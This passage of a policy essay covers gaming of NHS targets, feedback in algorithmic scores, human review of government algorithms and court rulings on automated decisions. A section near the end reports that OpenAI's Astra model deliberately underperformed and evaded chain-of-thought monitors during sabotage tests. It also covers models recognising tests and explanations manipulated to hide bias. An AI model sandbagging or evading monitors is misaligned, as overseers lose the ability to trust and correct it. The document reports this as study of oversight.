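*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines how these problems affected England's National Health Service (NHS). From 2001, the government gave each NHS organisation a published yearly star rating, which combined about 50 kinds of target into one score. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood called "targets and terror", managers with poor results faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs.

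Reported performance improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004, although more people were using the departments. From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only 40%. After the target became an important part of their star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

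The rest of the UK did not use star ratings. In March 2003, almost no patients in England had reportedly waited more than 12 months for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of those on waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. If times are recorded accurately, the number of responses should fall gradually as the time gets longer. Some services instead reported a spike at eight minutes, the target, which strongly suggested that staff had changed slightly longer times to meet it. Services also disagreed about which calls were life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%, so the same percentage of calls reached on time could reflect very different performance.

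Hospitals found other ways to meet the emergency department target. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of treating them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. To meet a separate target for finding emergency patients a bed, staff moved trolleys into hallways and called them beds.

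The worst harm occurred in care that the targets did not cover. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not count. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. Patient surveys suggest that some of it was. The share of surveyed patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. The official figure for 2004–05 was 96%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the gap still casts serious doubt on the official figures.

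LSE, Bevan's university, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who had no doubt that the system reduced waiting times by making managers concentrate on them. That seems right, but the case of the eye patients shows that this focus can also do harm. A supervisor who knows only that a hospital met its target cannot tell whether care improved, whether the improvement harmed other patients, or whether staff changed the records.

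Targets can also discourage people from doing better than they have to. Bevan and Hood describe how Soviet planners based each year's targets on the previous year's output. A sensible factory director therefore exceeded the plan by 5%, but never by 25%, since that would have made the next target much harder. A benefits office might also hold back if ministers raised its accuracy target after every good year.

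### How people adapt to scores

Scores can change people's behaviour even when nobody falsifies anything. Burk (2021), in *Algorithmic Legal Metrics*, argues that legal scores would do this even if they were accurate. He draws on studies of US credit scores and law school rankings. A long credit history improves a person's score, so advisers may tell people to keep old accounts they no longer need. Law schools offer discounts to students with high test scores because those scores improve a school's ranking, while spending on volunteer legal work does not.

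Some scores help make their own predictions come true. Burk points out that people with low credit scores pay higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. Police who patrol an area because software predicted crime there will detect more of the crime there. In such cases, using the score makes it appear more accurate, and an auditor who only compared predictions with recorded outcomes would be satisfied.

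This becomes a bigger problem when developers retrain a system on records it helped to create. Suppose two districts each make 5,000 claims, and 10% of the claims in each contain errors. The model sends investigators to 900 claims in the first district and 100 in the second. If we assume for simplicity that the chosen claims are as likely to contain errors as the rest, investigators find 90 errors in the first district and 10 in the second.

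The error rate among investigated claims is 10% in both districts. But if the developers assume that every uninvestigated claim is correct, they will calculate an error rate of 1.8% in the first district and 0.2% in the second. The next model will then rate the first district as nine times as risky, which may lead to even more investigations there.

Burk's evidence comes mainly from private scores, and much of what he says about legal scores is prediction. For example, he expects child-protection scores to add to parents' stress, which could put their children at greater risk, but he does not show that this has happened. Governments also often want to change behaviour. If a benefits office's score led people to report their earnings sooner, the office could reasonably call that a success.

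Slee thinks people's incentive to adapt to a score depends on how hard it is for them to change the facts that go into it, how much those changes affect the score, and how much the result matters to them. A pilot may therefore be misleading, because people have little reason to adapt before important decisions depend on the score.

Adapting to a score is different from cheating. Slee mentions families in Allegheny County who feel they must avoid support services because contact with those services could raise their child-protection score. The county's data about these families would be accurate, but they would lose help. In Ontario, welfare caseworkers sometimes entered false data so that the software would give the result their professional judgment supported. An auditor who looked only for false entries would catch the caseworkers but miss the harm to the families.

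### Keeping the rule secret

Agencies often keep scoring rules secret so that people cannot adapt to them, as DWP does with parts of its fraud model. Slee notes that Google gives a similar reason for keeping its search formula secret, but that a secret tax system would be unacceptable. People have to be able to find out what the law requires of them, even if this helps some avoid tax.

Slee's three conditions could help an agency decide what to publish. Claimants cannot change their age, so telling them that a model uses it gives them little opportunity to cheat. If the model uses the time of day when they apply, which they can easily change, the agency has a stronger reason for secrecy. But it also has a reason to stop using the time of day, since anyone who discovers that the model uses it can avoid suspicion. Even where secrecy is justified, the agency could show the rule to auditors and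 courts.

Publishing a rule can also benefit whoever runs it. According to Burk, the US financial industry first opposed revealing how credit scores work, saying people would manipulate them. It later encouraged people to improve their scores, and Burk suspects it did so to sell more loans and credit reports. Disclosure would not prevent the effects on behaviour that concern him, and might strengthen them.

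### Optimising what is easy to measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that machine learning would make the problem with proxies worse. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can easily test which message persuades someone to vote for its candidate.
2. It works badly for goals that are hard to measure, such as helping that person work out which candidate would be best for society.
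3. Machine learning lets people search through far more strategies, so it helps them more with the easily measured goals.
4. People will therefore use proxies for what they care about, and stronger optimisation will gradually separate the proxies from the real goals.

One of his examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. A benefits office could have the same problem with its refusal letter. Software that writes and tests 4,000 versions of the letter is more likely than a manager who tries four to find one that hides the right of appeal, perhaps with wording that nobody recognises as misleading.

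Christiano argues that this may happen, but he did not test it in an experiment. His argument also depends on measurement improving more slowly than optimisation. An office could use the same technology to check thousands of refusals for mistakes, which would give it a better measure than appeals. But those checks would be useful only if people first made sure that the software could recognise a mistake.

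OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in September 2025 that language models can sometimes recognise a test, which further complicates the testing of AI systems. The people responsible for a system may also present it selectively to auditors.

### Protecting the figures

Using several measures is a good way to reduce the effect of luck. If the benefits office averages two independent tests with equal noise, the noise variance halves. In the earlier example, a model with an average score 2 points above the rest should then actually be about 1.33 points better, instead of 1.

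Using several measures is less effective against gaming. England had about 50 kinds of target, but managers could still neglect whatever those targets missed. Bevan and Hood cite a model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which suggests that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones can prevent significant distortion when important parts of the work go unmeasured. Combining measures into one score can also hide failures. A hospital organisation with the top rating could have a dangerously bad clinical service, so the public also needs to see the separate results.

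Auditors can make gaming harder by not revealing which cases or dates they will check. Bevan and Hood want monitoring to be "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time". Hospitals that knew when officials would measure waiting times could bring in extra staff for that period. If auditors picked the period at random afterwards, hospitals would have to keep waits short all year, as patients want.

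Auditors can also catch false records with small random samples. Suppose an ambulance service has falsified 5% of its recorded response times. If auditors compare 60 random records with the original call recordings, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false time. They need recordings that the service cannot alter, though. This method also would not show that the service had moved its ambulances away from rural areas to meet the target.

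Data from an independent source can reveal that kind of harm. The patient surveys exposed problems with the hospital figures, and the benefits office could ask a random sample of refused claimants whether they knew they could appeal. But that survey might become less reliable if managers' bonuses depended on it, because staff could coach claimants on what to say.

Auditors need independence too. In Soviet industry, the officials who supervised factories depended on the same production figures as the factory managers, so they tolerated or even encouraged gaming. If a software company pays its auditor and can replace them, the auditor has a similar reason to avoid awkward findings. Having the government pay instead does not fully solve this, because ministers also like good figures. Bevan and Hood raise the possibility that the English government avoided looking for gaming that might spoil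 its reported successes. An auditor who has a secure budget and reports to the legislature would have less to lose by finding faults.

### What inspectors have to understand

Accurate, independent figures can still measure the wrong thing, so someone also has to inspect the rule and the measure from time to time. O'Reilly's fourth step, a periodic deeper analysis, calls for this. In England, visiting inspectors uncovered some of the gaming that routine reports had missed. Bevan and Hood add that inspectors of nursing homes in the US and Australia nearly always get a useful tip from a staff member, and they think a visit might have exposed the high death rate among children having heart surgery at a Bristol hospital, because staff there were distressed about it.

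The case of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who killed at least 215 patients, shows why statistics may not be enough. A later analysis found that monitoring deaths at doctors' practices would have identified him in 1988. The same monitoring would also have put many innocent doctors under suspicion. Shipman seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was suspected, and Bevan and Hood argue that if he had known how many deaths would trigger an investigation, he would probably have stayed below that number.

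Oversight by measurement requires some understanding of the system once it includes inspection, but less than Danaher wants. An inspector of ambulance services needs to know when the clock starts and who can change the recorded time. An inspector of the benefits office needs to read the refusal letter and ask why managers treat appeals as a measure of mistakes. Both inspectors mostly need to understand the system's design, which they can do without following a learned model's formula or expecting every claimant to follow it.

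She may need to know more about the rule if the office retrains its model on its own investigations. To check whether the model unfairly targets one district, she would have to examine the training data and learn how a claimant's district affects the score. She could see that effect directly in a readable model, but if the model were opaque, she would have to rerun claims with the district changed and check for other facts that might stand in for it. She would need to repeat this after each retraining, because the new model might depend on different facts.

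## Whether human reviewers oversee better when they understand

Inspectors look at a system only occasionally. For everyday protection, most governments rely on *human review*, which requires a person to check an automated result or be able to override it. That person is usually the official handling the case, and laws often expect the official to understand the software. If understanding improves oversight, these officials should catch more mistakes when they know how the software works.

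### What the laws ask of officials

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance papers and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes on its own. The best known of these is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Canada's directive, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal system is likely to have a high impact. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines the word, but Green finds that they expect reviewers to be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on its recommendation.

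Green argues that none of these duties reliably protects people. A ban on fully automated decisions doesn't affect most of the systems people object to, because an official already has the final say in them. An agency can also get around the ban by having someone approve every result without looking at it. The more demanding duties assume that officials can tell good recommendations from bad ones, and he thinks most of the research shows they can't.

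### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

People often defer to automated systems and check less carefully when using them, a tendency called *automation bias*. It leads to *omission errors*, in which the reviewer misses a problem because the software raised no alarm, and *commission errors*, in which the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. A benefits investigator would make a commission error if she demanded repayment from a flagged claimant whose payslips were in order.

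*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves. Green describes a similar problem among police in London, who judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training helps a little, but studies have found automation bias even in people explicitly instructed to verify the system's output.

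Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. In several parts of the US, judges have often detained defendants whom a risk tool recommended releasing and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In Kentucky, judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first, then drifted back to their old habits. This fits the finding by Angelova and colleagues that most judges did worse than a bail algorithm when they overrode it.

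*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) suggests that the task affects whether people more often rely on an algorithm too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). Most evidence of automation bias comes from tasks like medical diagnosis, where people could in principle find out the truth at the time. Most evidence of aversion comes from forecasts, such as whether a defendant will return to court, where every method is sometimes wrong and people lose patience with the software after seeing it fail.

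Green also points out that an agency usually adopts software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to decide when its predictions are wrong. Judging this can be harder than making a prediction from scratch.

Counting how often officials override the software does not show whether they override the right decisions. Suppose a benefits office's model flags 1,000 claims, 400 of which contain errors, and reviewers cancel 200 of the flags. If they choose at random, they will cancel about 80 correct flags and 120 wrong ones, and precision will stay at 40%. If they have some skill, the same number of overrides might remove 40 correct flags and 160 wrong ones, raising precision to 45%. European and UK data protection authorities have nevertheless warned that if staff agree with a system too often, they may treat its decisions as fully automated. An office could keep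 its agreement rate low enough by cancelling flags at random.

### Reassurance and blame

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions defended its fraud model partly by pointing out that a person makes every decision. Green thinks such reassurance can do harm because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to use and shifts blame from the people who chose it to the staff who operate it.

His main example is Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the three companies behind the system also blamed the investigators. But the chief also said the system was wrong 96% of the time, so a perfect reviewer would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches.

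Green finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to show a judge the score unless it may change the sentence, so the court still has to decide whether the score is good enough to use, even when judges have discretion.

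These examples show officials using human review as a defence. They don't show that governments would have rejected the systems without it, and Green does not try to measure whether they would have.

### Proof before use

Green does not want to remove people and let the software decide alone. He proposes that an agency justify both the system and the human review before it uses either:

1. The agency asks whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban facial recognition by police, for instance, however accurate it became.
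2. It considers how much the decision depends on judgment about individual circumstances, and whether tests show that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for what is at stake.
3. If officials are to work with the algorithm, the agency tests them together, first with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with practitioners. It goes ahead only if decisions improve and the reviewers can do what the policy expects of them.
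4. It publishes its case, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.
5. After adoption, it keeps checking how staff use the system, for example by comparing overrides across racial groups.

Under this scheme, an agency could leave a routine decision mostly to a well-tested algorithm, since too much human involvement might make the results worse. It would not use an untested algorithm for a decision that needs a lot of judgment. In cases between these extremes, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm helped them.

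Walter (2023), in a policy brief, sets almost the same condition, that governments should use human monitors only where there is proof that the monitors prevent harm in the case at hand. This seems right, and it supports more measurement, because the agency has to test its reviewers as well as its software. But Green's default exempts existing practice from the same test. Nobody had to prove that New York's judges could predict missed court dates before they began deciding bail. If an agency kept its officials because an algorithm had not passed the test, it might be keeping the less accurate of the two.

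### Apartment prices with the formula on show

Laws that require understanding assume it will help reviewers notice mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the US. Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with help from a model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predicted price. The researchers varied whether participants saw the model's formula or only its predictions, and whether the model used two of the facts or all eight.

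The simplest version used two facts about an apartment, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot of floor area. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw this formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they did understand the rule. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model, although almost everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

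The researchers then showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, making it far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than people who could not. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median.

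Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. Guessing the model's prediction first may also have fixed a high number in their minds. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, the formula again made people worse at this, except those who also saw a red warning that the apartment was unusual.

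These results suggest two small changes to human review. First, a benefits investigator could write down her opinion of a file before she sees the score. Green also mentions evidence that asking people to decide first can help. Second, the software could warn her when a claim is unlike the ones it was trained on. The warning is harder to provide, because the office needs some way to recognise unusual claims. The researchers knew which apartments were odd because they had chosen them.

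These experiments are good evidence against assuming that a readable model, which Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions, will by itself make reviewers more alert. They don't justify preventing officials from seeing how a model works. The participants were members of the public who had no expertise in property and received a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50, whereas a benefits investigator has more experience and more at stake.

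### Professionals who knew that the software discriminated

A reviewer might understand one important fact about a rule without following the whole formula. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in a 2023 experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

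The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers and to play a game in which they could return borrowed money. The professionals then looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their choices had done. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 got advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 got advice from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

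The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the grade that system gave for each characteristic, which might be two pluses for being male or two minuses for being female. The professionals still followed the generic system as often as the fair one.

The systems also changed whom professionals chose. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, those who used the fair system favoured neither gender, and those who used the generic system favoured men. The generic system also led professionals to discriminate against Italians, and the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

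Participants followed the systems' advice in only 55% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance, according to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues. They often overrode both systems in favour of the kind of applicant they already preferred, so the researchers describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

The payments may explain part of the result. Most participants would have earned more by following either system every time, and nobody paid them to be fair. The experiment is therefore a fairly realistic test of how people behave at work, but a poor test of what they do when their only task is to prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override the software.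 EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends guidelines on when to override, continuous monitoring of the results, and giving decision-makers data about their own performance and possible biases.

The participants knew what was wrong and could reject the advice, but they had little reason to. Understanding the problem was not enough, as was also the case with Robodebt's lawyers.

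### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from public officials who knew very little about how their software worked. Allegheny County gives its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The staff decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or more, the software marks the call as a mandatory screen-in, and staff need a supervisor's approval to override this.

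After the tool went into use in August 2016, a technical fault caused some database searches to return zeros, so staff saw wrong scores. Most were close to the correct score, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and examined what staff did in 11,802 cases. It would have been unethical to set this up as an experiment, because staff would have been given false information about children at risk.

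Staff used the tool. They still investigated about 45% of calls, but shifted towards those with high scores. However, they did not follow it blindly. They screened in 66% of the calls that the software marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others.

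They were usually right to be suspicious. When social workers investigated calls in this range, they opened a case for more than half of those scored too low, compared with 15% of the rest. These decisions are better evidence than the recalculated score, which is only another prediction, because they were made after someone had visited the family.

The software did not explain its scores or show the facts behind them, but staff had independent information. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether an explanation would have helped. It might have let staff notice that a figure was wrong, or it might have led them to trust the summary and stop checking the records.

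The study looked back at one county and cannot separate the effects of experience, records and time. Staff still followed more than half of the mistaken mandatory flags, and they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high, except among the highest scores. People who joined later, and had never worked without the tool, might do worse. Reviewers may also correct mistakes in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

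Even so, the hotline shows that reviewers can catch some mistakes without understanding the rule if they can check the case themselves. In many public offices, the best independent source of information is the person affected. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticizes research on human oversight for usually concentrating on the professional and neglecting that person. A claimant with irregular earnings knows her working hours better than any investigator, so an office could improve its reviews by asking her before it decides.

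### Ten minutes per claim or a month with the model

All these reviewers dealt with one case at a time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls such reviewers "in the loop". People "on the loop" monitor a system and step in when something looks wrong, and people "over the loop" set its goals and review its overall performance. Green's survey is explicitly about people who judge a particular result when the software produces it.

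An investigator who spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 flagged claims works about 167 hours, or roughly a month. The office could instead give that month to a specialist who examines the whole system by reading the code, studying the training data and running tests. The blank-date fault from the audit example affected one claim in 1,000, so the investigator would come across it about once. The specialist might find it in the rules and then search every file for it.

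The apartment study gives a small example of this, because the formula that distracted participants also helped the researchers find the model's weakness. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments the model would misprice because they had read the formula and seen how much it added for each bathroom. They say this would have been harder with a black box.

Research on operators also suggests that specialists work in better conditions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite findings that time pressure and complicated tasks may make people rely too much on software, and that having to answer to others for their decisions makes them rely on it less. An auditor who has a month to work and must sign a public report should be under less time pressure than an operator and more accountable.

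This is encouraging, but no experiment described here gave some specialists a readable model and others an opaque one, then counted the faults each group found. Individual successes are weaker evidence than such an experiment would be, because specialists who miss a flaw in a model they have read seldom leave a record of it. In one known failure, Amsterdam's staff could read Smart Check but did not expect its bias to reverse. The evidence against front-line reviewers is therefore little guide to whether specialists oversee better when they understand a model.

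Green's own proposal depends on specialists. He says that people need to see an algorithm's source code, training data and development process to know how it works and how to interpret tests of it. He wants the agency and those who approve its plans to have this understanding before anyone uses the system, instead of expecting a caseworker to make up for its faults later.

### Explanations that people trust too much

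Agencies could try to make the reviewer's job easier by having software generate explanations of its results. Each explanation has to be *faithful*, meaning that it correctly describes what led to the result, and it has to help the reviewer decide better. An explanation can meet one requirement without meeting the other. The apartment formula was perfectly faithful, since it was the model itself, but it didn't help people notice the model's mistakes.

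After-the-fact explanations can fail to help reviewers spot errors. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. In one, this happened although the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked, much as people in the copying-machine experiment accepted an empty reason. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Facebook's news feed, which found that explanations helped users understand how the system worked but not judge whether its output was correct.

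Developers can also manipulate explanations. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) showed that training a neural network further could drastically change the explanations standard methods gave for it while hardly affecting its accuracy. A developer could use this to hide a bias from a regulator instead of removing it. The regulator would be unlikely to notice without the original model or its training data.

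Another approach is to study what happens inside a model, so that the reviewer does not have to rely on an account someone else prepared. This requires specialists and full access to the model. The methods also still work better on some problems than on others, as Goyal, Cen and Ho found when they tried to detect different kinds of lie.

### Language models that give reasons

Language models offer explanations that anyone can read. For example, an official could ask one to summarise a 300-page benefits manual. She can check this kind of explanation against its source by comparing a few passages. If she checks only the sentences in the summary, she may miss an exception that it leaves out, so she should also choose some pages of the manual at random and see whether the summary covers them.

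A model's account of its own reasoning is harder to check. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text may leave out factors that affected the answer. If a benefits office used such a model to assess claims, the text might look like the record of reasons a court would want and still be incomplete.

AI companies read these texts to look for dangerous behaviour, but recent evidence suggests that this method is becoming less dependable. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called it valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September with its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The overview says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its chain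 of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests, Astra deliberately performed badly without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more detailed OpenAI report that calls the decrease "substantial".

These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. The company found no sign of hidden messages in seemingly ordinary text, and it says Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than the earlier model. A benefits office would not normally tell its software to deceive anyone. But the company has little commercial reason to exaggerate this weakness, and it concludes that developers need ways to examine models besides reading their chains of thought. The office has a similar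 need, because an incomplete reason can mislead a claimant even if nobody intended to deceive her.

The office can test a stated reason with the method that Kleinberg and colleagues recommend, changing one fact and running the case again. Suppose the model recommends refusing a claim and gives a missing payslip as the reason. A reviewer can add a valid payslip and rerun the claim, repeating the test if the model's answers vary between runs. If the model still recommends refusal, the missing payslip was at most one of the reasons. If it now recommends payment, the payslip mattered in this case, though the model may still treat missing payslips differently for different groups. To check, the office would have to repeat the test on many claims and compare the results.

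## When people are owed reasons

An office that tests its stated reasons on many claims learns whether they are reliable in general. A claimant who has just lost her benefit may simply want to know why the office refused her claim. Suppose the office's system is accurate and makes no more mistakes about one group than about another. If it refused her correctly, the office might say that not explaining the decision did her no harm, because an explanation would not have changed the result.

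Courts have answered this argument in different ways. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), Chicago schools had suspended two pupils without a fair hearing. The US Supreme Court held that this violated the pupils' rights even if the suspensions were justified, but that each pupil could recover no more than one dollar if they were. English judges must usually refuse a remedy against a public body if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without its mistake. These rules concern unfair procedure in general, but they apply naturally to a failure to give reasons. Both assume that a court can find out whether the individual decision was right, which is difficult if nobody can say what it was based on.

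### Six rulings on automated decisions

Courts in six places have dealt with automated systems that people could not see into or could not effectively challenge.

| Ruling | What people could not see | What the court did | What it wanted someone to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston teachers' scores, US federal court, 2017 | A company's formula and code | Let teachers go to trial because they could not check their scores | The case |
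| Self-learning algorithms, France's Constitutional Council, 2018 | Rules that software might change by itself | Barred agencies from relying on such software alone unless they control and approve the changes | The rule and the case |
| SyRI, district court in The Hague, 2020 | The risk model, and whom it had flagged | Struck down the legislation behind the system | The rule and the case |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria, EU Court of Justice, 2025 | How a company had used a customer's data to rate her | Gave her a right to an explanation she could follow | The case |
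| BOSCO, Spain's Supreme Court, 2025 | The program's source code | Ordered the government to release it | The rule |
| Relief grants, South African High Court, 2025 | Very little | Struck down automated checks and a ban on new evidence | The rule, which the judge compared with the constitution |

The Houston school district used a statistical model to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and relied on these estimates when deciding whom to dismiss. SAS, the company that produced the model, treated its formula and code as trade secrets. The teachers argued that their scores were too inaccurate to use. The judge rejected this because the US constitution allows governments to use imprecise methods. But he let the teachers go to trial on a second argument, that they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district had admitted that it could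 not correct one teacher's score without rerunning the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's.

In the Houston ruling, the judge treated accuracy and checking as separate questions. A score could be lawful even if it was rough, but might be unlawful if nobody outside the company could verify it. The ruling is limited as a precedent because the district settled later in 2017, before trial, and a ruling at this level does not bind other courts. In the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

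An Austrian phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after software from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, rated her a poor credit risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow them. The Court suggested that the company might tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that this would reveal a trade secret, it would have to show the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh her interests against the company's.

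That kind of explanation would help someone whose result depended mainly on one or two facts, but it would be of little use to the tenant in the earlier example, whose score hardly changed whichever fact the developers altered.

France's Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws fit the constitution, had already upheld a law that let agencies make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. But it held that an agency must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to each person, in detail and in a form she can understand, how the agency applied it to her. An agency therefore cannot rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. It also cannot rely solely on one whose workings it must keep secret. If the person appeals, the agency must not decide the appeal by algorithm alone.

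This does not rule out all learned models, because developers usually train a model, test it and fix its contents before an office uses it, so it does not revise its own rules. The duty to explain in detail is a greater obstacle for an opaque model. An agency could still avoid both conditions by having an official make the final decision, since the conditions cover only decisions based on the algorithm alone.

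The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined records from several public bodies to find people who seemed likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. The government did not publish the risk model or tell people that it had flagged them. Without seeing the model, the court in The Hague could not check the government's claim that SyRI did not use deep learning, or tell whether SyRI discriminated against people in the poor neighbourhoods where the government had used it. The judges accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life, partly because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked. They did not find that SyRI was inaccurate or biased. In effect, the government had to show that SyRI was acceptable, and it could not do so while keeping the model secret.

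Spain's BOSCO program decides which households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a non-profit that campaigns for open government, learned that BOSCO was refusing some people who were entitled to the discount. Civio asked for the source code in 2018, and the government refused, citing intellectual property and security. Two lower courts agreed with the government, but the Supreme Court ruled for Civio in September 2025.

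BOSCO applies criteria that people wrote in a regulation, so a programmer can check the code against the regulation. The code of a learned model would be much less informative. The ruling also rests on freedom of information rather than on anyone's right to a discount, so people can use it without having been refused anything. A household that BOSCO has refused still needs someone to work out which line of code affected it.

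### A rule that everyone could read

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month to adults of working age who cannot support themselves. The social security agency checks applicants against government databases and asks their banks how much money each applicant received that month. It refuses the grant if the total is above 624 rand. Judge Leonard Twala struck down both checks in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025).

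Applicants could understand this rule, but they complained that it was wrong. Suppose a woman lets a neighbour who has no bank account receive 700 rand through hers. The bank check counts the money as her income, although she never had the use of it. Twala held that only regular income from work or investments, and regular support to which the applicant has a legal right, should count. The fault with the databases was that they were out of date, which both sides accepted. People's names stayed on them long after the entries had stopped being true.

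The woman could not have corrected the mistake by appealing, because the regulations did not let applicants introduce new evidence. The government conceded at the hearing that this made appeals too narrow. Twala deleted the word "not" from the regulation, so that it would let applicants rely on new information. The case qualifies the argument for reasons, because a full and honest explanation would have told the woman exactly why the agency refused her, but she could not have used it to correct the mistake.

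Twala also noted that the government budgeted for only 10.5 million recipients, although more than 18.3 million people had too little to live on. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when new regulations took effect. From these figures, he inferred that the government had designed the checks to save money. The fall in approvals by itself is weak evidence of mistakes, because the same regulations cut the income limit from 595 to 350 rand. The bank check is stronger evidence, because anyone can see from the rule that it counts money that is not income.

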